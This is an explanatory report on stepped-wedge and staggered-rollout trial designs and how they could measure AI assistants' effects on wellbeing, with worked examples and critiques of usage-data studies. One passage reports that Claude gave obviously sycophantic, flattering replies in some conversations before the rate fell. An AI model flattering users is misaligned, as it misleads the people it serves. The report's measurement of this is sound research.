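# Stepped-wedge and staggered-rollout designs for measuring how AI assistants affect population wellbeing

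## What are stepped-wedge trials and staggered rollouts?

A stepped-wedge trial is a randomised experiment in which every participant eventually receives the intervention. Participants are grouped into clusters, such as the residents of a region, the pupils of a school or the patients of a clinic. All clusters start without the intervention and then receive it one after another in random order, while researchers measure outcomes in every cluster throughout the trial. Health researchers have used the design since the 1980s to test vaccines, hospital routines and public health campaigns. Staggered rollouts are a broader category that includes any intervention introduced at different times in different places, whether or not the order is random.

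Stepped-wedge trials and staggered rollouts are both ways to separate the effect of an intervention from the effects of everything else that happens over the same period. Suppose a government gives every resident access to an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT that people talk to and give tasks to. Over the following year, average life satisfaction in the country rises from 7.0 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Nobody can tell from these two averages how much of the rise the assistant caused, because the year also included a summer, an election and perhaps a fall in food prices. To work that out, researchers would need to know the counterfactual, which is what life satisfaction would have been that year without the assistant. If it would have reached 7.2 anyway, the assistant had no effect, but if it would have fallen to 6.9, the assistant raised it by 0.3 points, more than the observed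 rise. No one can observe a counterfactual, so researchers have to find a stand-in for it.

People who never took up the assistant are usually a poor comparison group for those who did. Someone who has just lost a job may turn to an assistant for help with applications and is also likely to be unhappy. Comparing users with non-users would then wrongly attribute the unhappiness to the assistant. This problem is called confounding, where a third factor, here the job loss, influences both who gets the intervention and how they fare. Randomisation prevents it. If a coin flip decides who gets the assistant, nothing about a person's life can influence the decision, and with enough people the two groups will be alike, apart from chance differences, in everything except access to the assistant.

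In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomise whole towns, schools or clinics instead of individuals. They sometimes do this because the intervention, such as a radio campaign, can't be limited to selected individuals. They may also be concerned that people will share the intervention. For example, a woman with an AI assistant on her phone may use it to answer her husband's questions, which spoils the comparison if he is in the comparison group. The drawback is that people in the same town resemble each other, so a thousand people in ten towns provide less information than a thousand people randomised individually. In the simplest version, the parallel cluster trial, half of the clusters get the intervention and the other half go without it until the study is over. In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster eventually gets the intervention, and researchers randomise only when each one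 starts.

### The grid and its two readings

The design is easiest to understand as a diagram. *Reporting of stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid of four groups of clusters by five measurement periods. Below, 0 marks a period without the intervention and 1 a period with it.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
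| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row might represent five towns and each column three months. Every row starts at 0 and ends at 1, and the staircase between the zeros and ones is the "wedge" in the design's name. A step is the point when a row switches from 0 to 1. Some trials add a transition period after each step, while staff are still putting the intervention in place, and exclude that period's data from the analysis.

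*Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* (Davey, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the "horizontal" and "vertical" information in a grid like this one. Reading across a row compares the same towns before and after their step. Reading down a column compares towns that have the intervention with towns still waiting for it in the same period. Only periods 2, 3 and 4 allow the column comparison, because no town has the intervention in period 1 and every town has it in period 5.

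A hypothetical example shows why an analyst wants both comparisons. Suppose every town starts with a life satisfaction of 7.0, satisfaction rises by 0.1 per period for unrelated reasons, and the assistant adds 0.2 as soon as it arrives. Group 2 is then at 7.1 in period 2 and 7.4 in period 3, when it has the assistant. Across the row, the assistant seems to have added 0.3, but 0.1 of that is the background rise. Down the column for period 3, towns with the assistant are at 7.4 and waiting towns are at 7.2, which gives the true effect of 0.2.

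That comparison was right only because all the towns started out equally happy. If the towns in groups 1 and 2 had always been 0.15 points happier, the column comparison would have given 0.35. Comparing each town with itself along a row removes such lasting differences. Analysts use a statistical model to combine these row comparisons with the column comparisons, which account for the passage of time.

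Subtracting the average outcome in all the cells marked zero from the average in all the cells marked one gives a biased estimate of the effect. In this grid the zeros fall on average in period 2 and the ones in period 4, so drift alone adds 0.2 to the crude difference, which comes to 0.4, twice the true effect. *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and Grimshaw, 2019) points out that few other randomised designs create confounding by their very construction. Of the ten completed analyses that Davey and colleagues found from 2010 to 2014, one made no adjustment for time trends.

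Researchers also have to choose whom to survey in each cell of the grid. In a repeated cross-section, they draw a fresh sample each time. Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues give the example of the Devon Active Villages trial, which brought a physical activity programme to 128 English villages over four periods. Researchers posted a survey to a new random sample of households at each of five time points. In a cohort, researchers go back to the same people. Nobody can join a closed cohort after the start, while people can join and leave an open one.

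A Dutch trial in 17 nursing homes is an early example of a stepped-wedge trial with a wellbeing outcome (Hemming, Haines and colleagues, 2015, *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*). The researchers randomly assigned the homes to one of five dates for starting a programme to detect and manage depression. They followed an open cohort of residents from 2009 to 2011, which means some residents joined during the trial. After adjustment for calendar time, the estimated prevalence of depression was 7.3% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 13.7%), so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

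A cohort usually needs fewer people for the same precision, because each person serves as their own baseline. But its members age, and some move away or tire of questionnaires, whereas fresh samples reflect whoever lives in the town at the time. Recruiting during the trial can also introduce bias, because people who sign up once their town has the intervention may differ from those who signed up before. Yakimova, Wiggins and colleagues (2025), in *Role of recruitment bias in stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials*, examined 64 trials published in 2023 and rated 35 of them at high risk of bias from randomisation or recruitment. In a trial of an AI assistant, enthusiasts might be more willing than indifferent residents to fill in a survey about their new tool.

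### Where the design comes from

The methodologists Cook and Campbell discussed "experimentally staged introduction" in a 1979 textbook, but the name "stepped wedge" and the first real example come from a hepatitis B vaccine study in The Gambia. When the vaccine became available in the early 1980s, doctors knew that it prevented infection, but not how long the protection would last or whether it would prevent liver cancer, which hepatitis B can cause decades later. The Gambia could not introduce the vaccine everywhere at once. Duke Global Health Institute's *Core Guide* quotes the Gambia Hepatitis Study Group's reasons for its design, including the vaccine's cost and short supply, the difficulty of randomising individual children, and the wish for comparison groups from the same period. The researchers gave each of the country's 17 vaccination teams a random date for adding the vaccine to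 its routine.

The rollout ran from July 1986 to February 1990 and included 124,577 children, of whom 61,065 received the hepatitis vaccine, according to *The Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study (GHIS)* (2014) from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency. To be able to identify the children once they were adults, the researchers took prints of a hand and a foot. They also moved the routine tuberculosis injection, which leaves a scar, to the left forearm for children who had the hepatitis vaccine and to the right forearm for those who had not.

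About twenty years later, Peto, Mendy and colleagues (2014), in *Efficacy and effectiveness of infant vaccination against chronic hepatitis B*, found current infection in 0.8% of the fully vaccinated and 12.4% of the unvaccinated. They found vaccination records for only 28% of the young adults they recruited, so the groups were small (255 and 475 people), but a gap that wide leaves little doubt. IARC hoped to have results on liver cancer by 2017, but in 2022 *The Global Impact of Hepatitis B Vaccination on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* still listed that outcome as unreported.

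Few others followed for a long time. Brown and Lilford (2006) searched the literature for *The stepped wedge trial design* and found 12 studies or protocols, most often on HIV, no two of which used the same method of analysis. Hussey and Hughes supplied a common method in 2007, with a model for the analysis and a way to calculate a trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Yakimova and colleagues counted 2 papers on the design in PubMed for 2006, 76 for 2016 and 229 for 2023.

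A reporting standard came in 2018, as an extension of CONSORT, the checklist that medical journals use for randomised trials. It has 26 items. Authors must draw their grid, explain why they chose a stepped wedge over something simpler, and state how they allowed for time. (CONSORT itself has since had a new edition, the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), but the grid and its vocabulary come from the extension.)

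Health services like the design partly because they often lack the capacity to introduce a programme everywhere at once. Brown and Lilford give the example of an anti-smoking campaign with a single team of facilitators, who can only visit one school after another. Since the schools have to go in some order anyway, the organisers can draw lots, which is also a fair way to decide who goes first. The other common reason is reluctance to withhold something that people already believe in. A minister who has announced a programme does not want to deny it to half the country's towns so that they can serve as a control group, and a mayor is more willing to join a trial that promises the programme to everyone.

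*Reported problems and responses during the conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (Taylor, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) tallies the stated reasons for using the design in 84 trials. Researchers wanted all sites to receive the intervention in 51% of trials, needed to stagger it in 49%, and cited ethics or equity in only 16%. A parallel trial can also offer the intervention to its control clusters afterwards, which weakens the ethical argument. The trials were mostly small, with a median of 10 clusters and 4 start dates, about the size of the grid above.

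The capacity argument applies only partly to AI assistants. A company can switch on software for a whole country overnight, and software isn't scarce in the way the Gambian vaccine was. When an assistant arrives in stages, the reason is more likely to be licences, staff training or an employer's caution.

### When somebody chose the order

In most staggered rollouts, somebody chooses the order rather than drawing lots. Sure Start, a British programme for young children in deprived neighbourhoods, is an often-lamented example. The government rejected a trial with control areas as unacceptable, but then introduced the local programmes in six waves between 1999 and 2003. Brown and Lilford argue that drawing lots for the waves would have shared out the programme impartially and allowed a fair scientific comparison. The evaluators, who had £20 million to spend, had to compare 260 Sure Start communities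 with 50 that were due to join later. Nobody had taken measurements before the programme began, so they could not separate its effects from changes that were already under way.

A staggered rollout of this kind produces the same grid as a stepped-wedge trial, but the two can differ in how towns are assigned to groups. If a lottery put towns in group 1, they differ from the others only by chance, and statisticians can estimate how large such differences are likely to be. If a manager chose them, the reason may be that they were richer, more enthusiastic or in trouble, and any of these could also affect how their residents' wellbeing changed over the following year. Comparing groups down a column of the grid then means comparing towns where wellbeing may already have been following different trends. Researchers can still learn from such rollouts, but they have to assume a comparability between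 groups that a lottery would have provided.

Even so, a staggered rollout is far better than a plain before-and-after comparison. In Michigan, a package of measures against bloodstream infections in intensive care appeared to cut infections by 80%, but that figure came from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. English hospitals then tried a similar package in a study called Matching Michigan, in which four groups of intensive care units started at different times between 2009 and 2011, without randomisation. Infections fell there too, which at first looked like success, but they were also falling in units that had not started yet. Hemming, Haines and colleagues report that the study found no evidence of any effect beyond the secular trend, the change that would have happened anyway. The package may have done nothing, or the waiting units may have heard about it and begun early,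 in which case the comparison hid a real benefit. A trial of an AI assistant would be hard to interpret for the same reason if people in the waiting towns could download the assistant themselves.

### Whose wellbeing?

The trials above mostly concern outcomes that are easier to define than wellbeing, such as infection. In this report, wellbeing covers four things that researchers measure with questionnaires: life satisfaction (a person's overall judgment of their life), mood (how they have felt over the past day or week), loneliness, and symptoms of depression and anxiety. These don't necessarily change together. For example, an assistant might make someone less lonely in the evenings without changing their life satisfaction.

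A population-level effect is the change in average wellbeing across everyone in the cluster, whether or not they use the assistant. It is often much smaller than the effect on users. Suppose 40% of a town starts using the assistant and their life satisfaction rises by an average of 0.2 points as a result. If nobody else is affected, the town's average rises by 0.08 points.

But other people may well be affected. If users spend less time with their friends, and the friends who do not use the assistant lose 0.1 points each, the average rises by only 0.02, while a study that interviewed only users would report a rise of 0.2. Effects on other people can also be beneficial. Peto and colleagues tested 3,506 Gambian children born after vaccination had become universal. They estimated that about 350 had missed some or all of their doses, and that about 35 of those would have been infected at the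 old rates. They found nine infections in the entire sample, which suggests that the vaccinated children were protecting the others.

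## Why can usage data not show whether an assistant changes wellbeing?

Usage data covers only people who already have the assistant, so it provides no comparison with people who don't. Companies that run AI assistants record details such as how many minutes each person spends on the product, on how many days, and for what kind of task. A company can survey some of its users about their wellbeing and match the answers to these records. This costs far less than a trial, and nobody has to wait for the assistant.

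*Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is a study of this kind by Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. The researchers surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and reached 624 of them again in September. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) lists the four outcomes: life satisfaction, capability (how able people feel), self-knowledge (how well they know their own mind) and relationships. The researchers matched the answers to 28 days of usage records, according to *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

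Among users of the chat version of Claude, active minutes, active days, number of conversations and time since joining were all nearly uncorrelated with each of the four wellbeing outcomes. Even the heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not report clearly lower wellbeing, though those groups were small. These details come from *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a summary of the study on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

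Intentional use was more strongly related to wellbeing. Anthropic uses the term to mean using AI on purpose rather than out of habit, and feeling in control of it. Its correlation was 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. The square of a correlation is the share of variation two measures have in common, so intentional use shares about 13% of its variation with self-knowledge and 3% with life satisfaction.

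People who use assistants more deliberately also report higher wellbeing, but deliberate use may not be the cause. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel cut off from others may open it when they could have asked a friend. Either habit would produce these correlations even if Claude had no effect on anybody. Age could also produce some of them. Average intentionality rises from 3.54 out of 5 among 18- to 24-year-olds to 4.50 among people over 65, and 凤凰网 reports that the youngest group also scored lowest on all four outcomes. The correlations with capability and life satisfaction weakened when the researchers allowed for some people's tendency to give high ratings to everything.

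The result that drew most attention was a fall in average capability, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, among the 624 people who answered twice. The other three outcomes did not change significantly. The largest drop on a single question, 0.12, was on whether people were building new knowledge and skills. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, average capability fell by 0.27. In interviews, a quarter of the youngest group described at least one skill that had deteriorated, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

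Anthropic says it cannot tell whether AI caused the fall, because the study had no comparison group of non-users and did not test anyone's actual skills. It found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the fall, but that does not justify 凤凰网 telling readers not to blame AI. The records cover only Claude, so they miss whatever people did with other assistants. Any harm also need not grow with minutes of use. A student who hands over only the hardest hour of each week's work may be harmed more than one who chats all evening. And someone who starts an ambitious project may use Claude more and feel more capable because of the project, which could hide a harmful effect of Claude.

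### Other explanations for the fall

One explanation for the decline is the season. Anthropic notes that many young people start school or a new job in September. A student surrounded by stronger classmates, or a new employee still learning the job, may well feel less capable than in March. That would also explain why the decline was largest among the youngest, so the age pattern is not evidence against AI in particular.

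Surveying more people in the same two months would not help. Suppose September lowers everybody's score by 0.09, with or without an assistant. Researchers would measure a fall of about 0.09 whether they surveyed 600 users or 600,000, though the larger survey would have a narrower margin of error. Surveying for more years would help somewhat. If capability dipped every September and recovered by March, researchers could estimate the usual dip and subtract it. They still could not tell whether the dip would be as deep for students without an assistant, since every student in the data has one.

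A second group of explanations concerns the market, meaning new models, rival products and news about jobs. Claude changed between the two surveys. In spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained obviously sycophantic replies, which flatter the user or agree too readily. By September the figures were 1% and 0.5%, a drop Anthropic attributes partly to its efforts to make its models less sycophantic. People may have felt less capable in September because Claude praised them less. Or they may have read that employers were hiring fewer junior programmers, which could lower a young programmer's confidence even if they never used Claude.

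Model releases are hard to account for, even with a long series of surveys. September recurs every year, but a company releases a particular model only once, usually to all users at about the same time. Researchers then have no users without the new model to compare with, and no second release to check against.

People choose whether to use an assistant, so usage data have the same confounding problem as the earlier job-loss example. Heavier users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with life, but Anthropic notes that people with higher incomes may both use the tool more and have more satisfying lives. The study also found that men who used Claude more for emotional support rated their own capability lower. The conversations may have undermined their confidence, but it seems at least as likely that men who already felt unable to cope sought support.

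Selection can also distort changes over time. The people who use Claude most may be those whose jobs AI is already transforming, and their confidence might have fallen that year even if they had not used Claude. Surveying more Claude users cannot settle this, because they selected themselves in the same way. Comparing users with the general public does not help much either. About 70% of the users said life was going well or very well, similar to the public in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which Anthropic used, but that wave ran from 2017 to 2022. If Claude users are richer than average, they might also have been happier than the public even without Claude.

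People also choose whether to take part in a survey. Those who agree to answer questions about AI and their lives may be unusually keen on AI or unusually worried about it. They may also be more willing to sign up when things are going well. If so, their March scores would be higher than usual for them and would tend to fall back by September without any particular cause, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers would not remove this drift. Faisal reports that Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, questioned whether the sample could represent other people.

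The loss of respondents is the easiest problem to quantify. Only 28% of the March group answered in September. Among those people, the average capability score fell from 4.21 to 4.12, so the fall does not come from comparing two different groups. But the missing 72% may have changed differently. If their capability rose by an average of 0.04 points, the whole March group would show no fall. Anthropic could check whether the people who dropped out had different scores in March or used Claude differently, but neither check would show how they felt in September. Paying or reminding more of the original people to answer would narrow this gap, but a larger first survey with the same dropout rate would not.

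The quality of the questions is a smaller problem here. Anthropic wrote its own instead of using established scales, and 凤凰网 reports an internal consistency of 0.60 to 0.69, below the minimum of 0.70 that researchers usually want. Internal consistency measures how closely the answers to the questions in each set go together. Random error in the answers does not lower an average, so it would not explain the fall. It does weaken correlations, but only moderately. With a consistency of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.10 between minutes of use and capability would appear as about 0.08.

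Researchers can also ask users how AI has affected them. Anthropic interviewed 578 people about their relationships, and 48% said that AI had not changed them, while 7% said they now turned to AI instead of asking other people for help. Of 535 people interviewed about their abilities, 80% said they had improved a skill or gained a new one. These answers help identify effects AI might have, but they are weak evidence that it has them, because each person has to guess how their life would have gone without AI.

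### Imitating a trial with survey data

Researchers can improve on usage data without randomising anybody by including people who don't use assistants, following both groups over time, and adjusting for the differences between them. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, using three waves of a US adult survey from June 2024 to January 2025.

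In an emulated trial, researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could take part, what each group would do, when follow-up would begin and what they would measure at the end. They then search existing data for people who happened to behave like each group. Here the trial would assign some adults to use generative AI at least several times a week and others to use it less or not at all. Of the 19,099 adults in the first survey, 2,862 (15%) were already using it that often. The outcome was the score on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, which is scored from 0 to 27.

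Usage data lack random assignment, and weighting is only a partial substitute. Suppose that 40% of frequent users are out of work, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that people out of work score 10 on the PHQ-9 and people in work score 5, however they use AI. Frequent users will then average 7.0 and everyone else 5.5, a 1.5-point gap due entirely to employment. Weighting removes this gap by counting some people more heavily, so that both groups have the same share of people out of work. In practice, analysts usually balance many characteristics at once. They estimate how likely each person was to be a frequent user and give more weight to people who were unlikely to be in the group they ended up in.

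This works for characteristics that the survey measured, which might include age, income and earlier depression, but it doesn't remove the effect of other things that influence both AI use and mood, except to the extent that they correlate with the measured characteristics. If the survey didn't measure employment in the example above, most of the 1.5-point gap could remain.

Perlis and colleagues found that, after weighting, the change in frequent users' scores was 0.18 points lower than other people's (95% confidence interval, 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher). If the weighting worked, AI use probably did not have a large average effect on frequent users over those months, but it could have caused a small harm or a somewhat larger benefit. Because 15% of adults used AI that often, even a harm of 0.59 points to each of them would by itself raise the national average by only 0.09 points.

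The interval is wide partly because only 3,109 people (16%) returned for follow-up, a heavier loss than Anthropic's. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, fewer than 500 of them did. The researchers found no significant evidence that any kind of person responded differently, but a sample this size could easily miss a small vulnerable group. The results describe the assistants of two years ago.

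Reverse causation, where distress leads people to use an assistant rather than the other way round, can still bias the results after statistical adjustment. For example, a woman whose marriage is failing in June might ask an assistant for advice most evenings while she is still sleeping and eating normally and her PHQ-9 depression score is 4. By December she has separated from her husband and scores 12. In the data she is a frequent user who became depressed. Weighting can match her to people who also scored 4 in June, but not to people whose marriages were also failing, because her marital trouble had not yet affected her score.

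Usage data can also make an assistant look more helpful than it is. People often look for help when they feel worst and then recover on their own. If they recover faster than equally depressed people who never looked for help, an assistant that does nothing will seem to have worked. An assistant that does harm could therefore produce an estimate near zero, such as −0.18, because this recovery offset the harm.

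Someone who began using AI heavily in 2023 may also have felt most of the effect before the first survey in 2024. If analysts adjust for how depressed that person was in 2024, they remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. A real trial avoids this by measuring people before they receive the intervention.

### Why a single survey found more depression among users

Four months earlier, the same team had published a result that sounded different. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a cross-sectional study, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 adults in April and May 2025, asking each person about AI use and mood only once. About one in ten used generative AI daily, and their odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher, as Malay Mail (2026) reported. A 30% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. If 20% of other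 people had at least moderate depression, about 24.5% of daily users would. Among people aged 45 to 64, the odds were 50% higher, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

A single survey can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first. HealthDay's *Greater Generative AI Use Tied to More Depressive Symptoms* (2026) also notes that daily users were more often male, younger and better educated. Men generally report less depression than women, while young adults in the US report more than older ones. Ignoring sex would therefore tend to make the association look weaker than it is, while ignoring age would tend to make it look stronger.

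The emulated trial's researchers wrote that the earlier cross-sectional findings "may have arisen from confounding" (quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*). That is plausible, and the emulated trial is better evidence because it followed people over time. But the studies covered different periods, and one measured daily use while the other measured use several times a week, so confounding may not explain the whole difference. The emulated trial's conclusion that AI use is "unlikely to cause increased depressive symptoms among most US adults" seems too confident, because the study lost 84% of its participants and could not rule out reverse causation.

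### What company logs can and cannot reveal

The records of a large AI company cover far more people than any survey. OpenAI ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions to study how people use the assistant emotionally, without employees reading the conversations. It also surveyed selected users about their feelings towards ChatGPT and correlated the answers with features of their conversations. (The MIT Media Lab ran a companion study that randomised nearly 1,000 people.)

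Usage logs show who uses a product and how. They record when people log on and how long they stay, which people tend to misremember, and analysts can use them to estimate how common emotional conversations are. They also show what the assistant does. Anthropic got its figures on sycophancy by examining conversations. A questionnaire would probably have missed much of the sycophancy, since people don't always notice when they are being flattered.

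Usage logs omit people who never used the product and stop recording those who give it up. Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant, and 100 of them feel worse and stop within a month. A survey of active users six months later can reach at most the other 900, and may find them content. Feelings about the product are also a poor guide to wellbeing, because a person can like an assistant and still lose sleep from using it.

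Most importantly, logs contain no counterfactual. A log may record that a man talked to ChatGPT about his divorce from midnight until one, but OpenAI can't learn from it whether he would otherwise have phoned his sister, gone to sleep or lain awake. Collecting more conversations would not solve this. OpenAI could find out what difference ChatGPT makes to people like him by randomly choosing which of them get access later.

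## How does a stepped-wedge trial separate an assistant's effect from season, market and selection?

A cold winter or a stock market crash affects both the towns that have the assistant and the towns still waiting for it, so it cannot explain a difference between them in the same months. Because the order is random, the towns that go first are richer, unhappier or keener on the assistant than the others only by chance. Also comparing each town with its own past makes the estimate more precise but requires more assumptions.

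### The Hussey–Hughes model

Most analysts combine the two comparisons with a model from *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Hussey and Hughes, 2007). Hussey and Hughes wrote it for a trial in Washington State with the same grid of four groups and five periods as above. In that trial, 24 county health districts, six at a time, would start a programme in which patients with chlamydia or gonorrhoea bring medicine to their sexual partners.

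Applied to an AI assistant, the model describes each person's life satisfaction as a sum:

life satisfaction = overall mean + period effect + treatment effect × access + cluster effect + individual error

In symbols, for person k in town i in quarter j, this is Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + βⱼ + θXᵢⱼ + αᵢ + eᵢⱼₖ.

The overall mean, μ, is a starting level such as 7.0. The period effect, βⱼ, is a separate number for each quarter that applies to every town. It absorbs the season, the news and anything else that moves all towns by the same amount. Because each quarter has its own number, analysts do not have to assume that seasonal changes follow a straight line or any other shape.

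Access, Xᵢⱼ, is 1 if the town has the assistant in that quarter and 0 if it is still waiting. The researchers want to estimate the treatment effect, θ. The cluster effect, αᵢ, is how much happier or unhappier a town is than average throughout the trial, perhaps because it is rich or has high unemployment. The individual error, eᵢⱼₖ, covers everything else about a person, such as temperament or last night's sleep.

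The model has no term for self-selection into access, because a lottery sets each town's start date. It also has no term for an event that affects one town in one quarter, such as a factory closure, and most of the arguments about the model are about this omission.

### A worked example

Suppose every town starts at 7.0 on the scale from 0 to 10. The season adds 0, +0.10, +0.05, −0.10 and 0 in the five quarters, and the assistant lowers life satisfaction by 0.05 as soon as it arrives. With very large surveys, researchers would find these averages (bold means the group has access):

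| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 7.00 | **7.05** | **7.00** | **6.85** | **6.95** |
| Group 2 | 7.00 | 7.10 | **7.00** | **6.85** | **6.95** |
| Group 3 | 7.00 | 7.10 | 7.05 | **6.85** | **6.95** |
| Group 4 | 7.00 | 7.10 | 7.05 | 6.90 | **6.95** |

Group 3 gets the assistant in quarter 4. Its average falls from 7.05 over the three quarters before to 6.90 over the two quarters after. This drop of 0.15 is three times the true effect, because the quarters without the assistant fell in a better part of the year.

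Group 4 is still waiting in quarter 4, so its change shows the effect of the season. From quarter 3 to quarter 4, group 3 fell by 0.20 and group 4 by 0.15. The extra fall in group 3 is 0.05, which is the true effect. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

Hussey and Hughes give a formula for the error that comes from relying only on before-and-after differences. In this example, those differences range from −0.04 in group 1 to −0.15 in group 3 and average −0.09, almost twice the true effect. The error depends only on the season and the schedule, so researchers can calculate before the trial how much error a given season would cause.

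If a large employer in group 3's area closes in quarter 4 and lowers life satisfaction there by a further 0.10, group 3's average falls by 0.30 instead of 0.20, while group 4's still falls by 0.15. The comparison now gives −0.15, and researchers could not tell from these two groups' averages that the closure caused two thirds of it.

### How much each comparison counts

The full model uses all 20 averages. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Anticipation Effect in Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials*, give a formula for how much each one counts. The weights depend on how much of the variation in town averages comes from lasting differences between towns. Suppose that 1% of the variance in people's life satisfaction lies between towns (an intraclass correlation, or ICC, of 0.01) and that researchers survey about 100 people per town each quarter. Lasting differences then account for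 about half of the variance in the town averages, and the formula gives these weights:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | −0.15 | **0.30** | **0.15** | **0** | **−0.15** |
| Group 2 | −0.05 | −0.20 | **0.25** | **0.10** | **−0.05** |
| Group 3 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.25 | **0.20** | **0.05** |
| Group 4 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.30 | **0.15** |

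Multiplying each average in the first table by its weight and adding up the results gives exactly −0.05. The weights in every column add up to zero, so anything that moves all towns equally in a quarter cancels out. The bold weights add up to 1, so the full effect of the assistant remains. (Two of the bold weights are negative, which does no harm as long as the effect stays the same after it arrives.)

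The weights in each row nearly add up to zero, so lasting differences between groups mostly cancel too. If the towns in group 1 had always been 0.10 points happier than the others, the estimate would be too high by 0.015. An analyst who compared towns only within quarters, giving quarters 2, 3 and 4 the same total weight as the model does, would be off by 0.06. The model's error is smaller because it also compares each town with its own past. Girling and Hemming (2016), in *Statistical efficiency and optimal design for stepped cluster studies*, note that such comparisons are most useful when towns differ a lot, but that analysts have to weigh this benefit against the risk of confusing the intervention's effect with changes over time.

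The factory closure has less influence on the full model than on the simple comparison of two groups. Group 3's average in quarter 4 has a weight of 0.20, so a shock of −0.10 moves the estimate by −0.02, from −0.05 to −0.07, which is still 40% too large.

The lottery doesn't prevent this error, but it makes its direction random. The same towns could have been in any of the four groups. Their weight in quarter 4 would have been 0 in group 1, 0.10 in group 2, 0.20 in group 3 and −0.30 in group 4. These weights average zero, so the error from the closure also averages zero across the possible draws. Statisticians call this kind of error noise, as opposed to bias, which pushes the estimate in the same direction each time the trial is repeated. The error would have been bias if a manager had sent the assistant in quarter 4 to the towns where employers were about to close.

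Noise shrinks as the number of towns grows. If group 3 contains ten towns and the employer's closure affects only one of them, the estimate moves by −0.002, and unrelated events elsewhere partly cancel it. Surveying more people in the same few towns, or adding neighbouring towns that depend on the same employer, would not help, because the closure would affect them all.

Many stepped-wedge trials are too small to rely on this averaging. *The fixed-effects model for robust analysis of stepped-wedge cluster trials* cites an earlier review in which around 20% of studies had five or fewer clusters. Random assignment is still fair with so few towns, but one group can easily end up with most of the towns that have bad luck.

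### Seasons, market events and self-selection

The period effects remove a seasonal change completely only if it is the same everywhere. Suppose the dip of 0.10 in quarter 4 is an average of 0.20 in northern towns and nothing in southern ones. If the lottery happened to put only northern towns in group 3 and only southern towns in group 4, group 3 would fall by 0.30 from quarter 3 to quarter 4 and group 4 by 0.05. Comparing the two groups would give an estimate of −0.25, five times the true effect.

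Researchers can prevent this by drawing lots separately for the north and the south, so that each group has the same share of northern towns. Hussey and Hughes also suggest grouping clusters with similar expected trends into strata and giving each stratum its own period effects. Both methods require researchers to know in advance which towns have different seasons. Only a large number of towns protects against differences that nobody foresaw.

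The period effect also accounts for market events. If news of mass layoffs lowers life satisfaction by 0.10 in every town, the period effect absorbs the drop, even though it happens only once. This is the main advantage of a stepped-wedge trial over a long series of surveys of existing users.

An event can also change the assistant's effect, and period effects do not adjust for that change. An assistant that helps with job applications might lower life satisfaction by 0.05 in normal times but raise it by 0.05 during a wave of layoffs. If the layoffs begin in quarter 4 of the example, the model estimates an effect of −0.02, which is wrong both before and during the layoffs. This estimate is an average of the quarterly effects, with weights of 30%, 40% and 30% for quarters 2, 3 and 4. Quarter 5 has no weight because every town has the assistant by then.

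*How to achieve model-robust inference in stepped wedge trials with model-based methods?* (Wang, Wang and Li, 2024) shows how to estimate a separate effect for each calendar period except the last. In a talk of the same title, Wang (2026) applied the paper's methods to SMARThealth India, a trial of a mobile health programme in 18 primary health centres. The programme's effect on blood pressure varied significantly with calendar time, but not with how long a centre had had the programme. Wang suggests that a heatwave during the first rollout period may be one reason, and that ordinary care may also have improved over the trial.

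The lottery only partly solves self-selection, because it determines which towns have access but residents still choose whether to use the assistant. Suppose that in quarter 4, 40% of people in group 3's towns use it, and they average 6.55 while non-users there average 7.05. The gap of 0.50 mostly reflects who chose to use it. Comparing the users with everyone in the waiting towns, who average 6.90, gives −0.35, which is also wrong. The waiting towns contain the same kind of people, but nobody knows which of them would have used the assistant.

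The fair comparison is between everyone in the towns with access, who average 6.85, and everyone in the waiting towns. The difference is −0.05. This is the intention-to-treat effect, which measures what happens when everyone in a town is offered the assistant, whether or not they use it. It is harder to detect when fewer people take up the offer, but a government would want to know it when deciding whether to offer the assistant to everyone.

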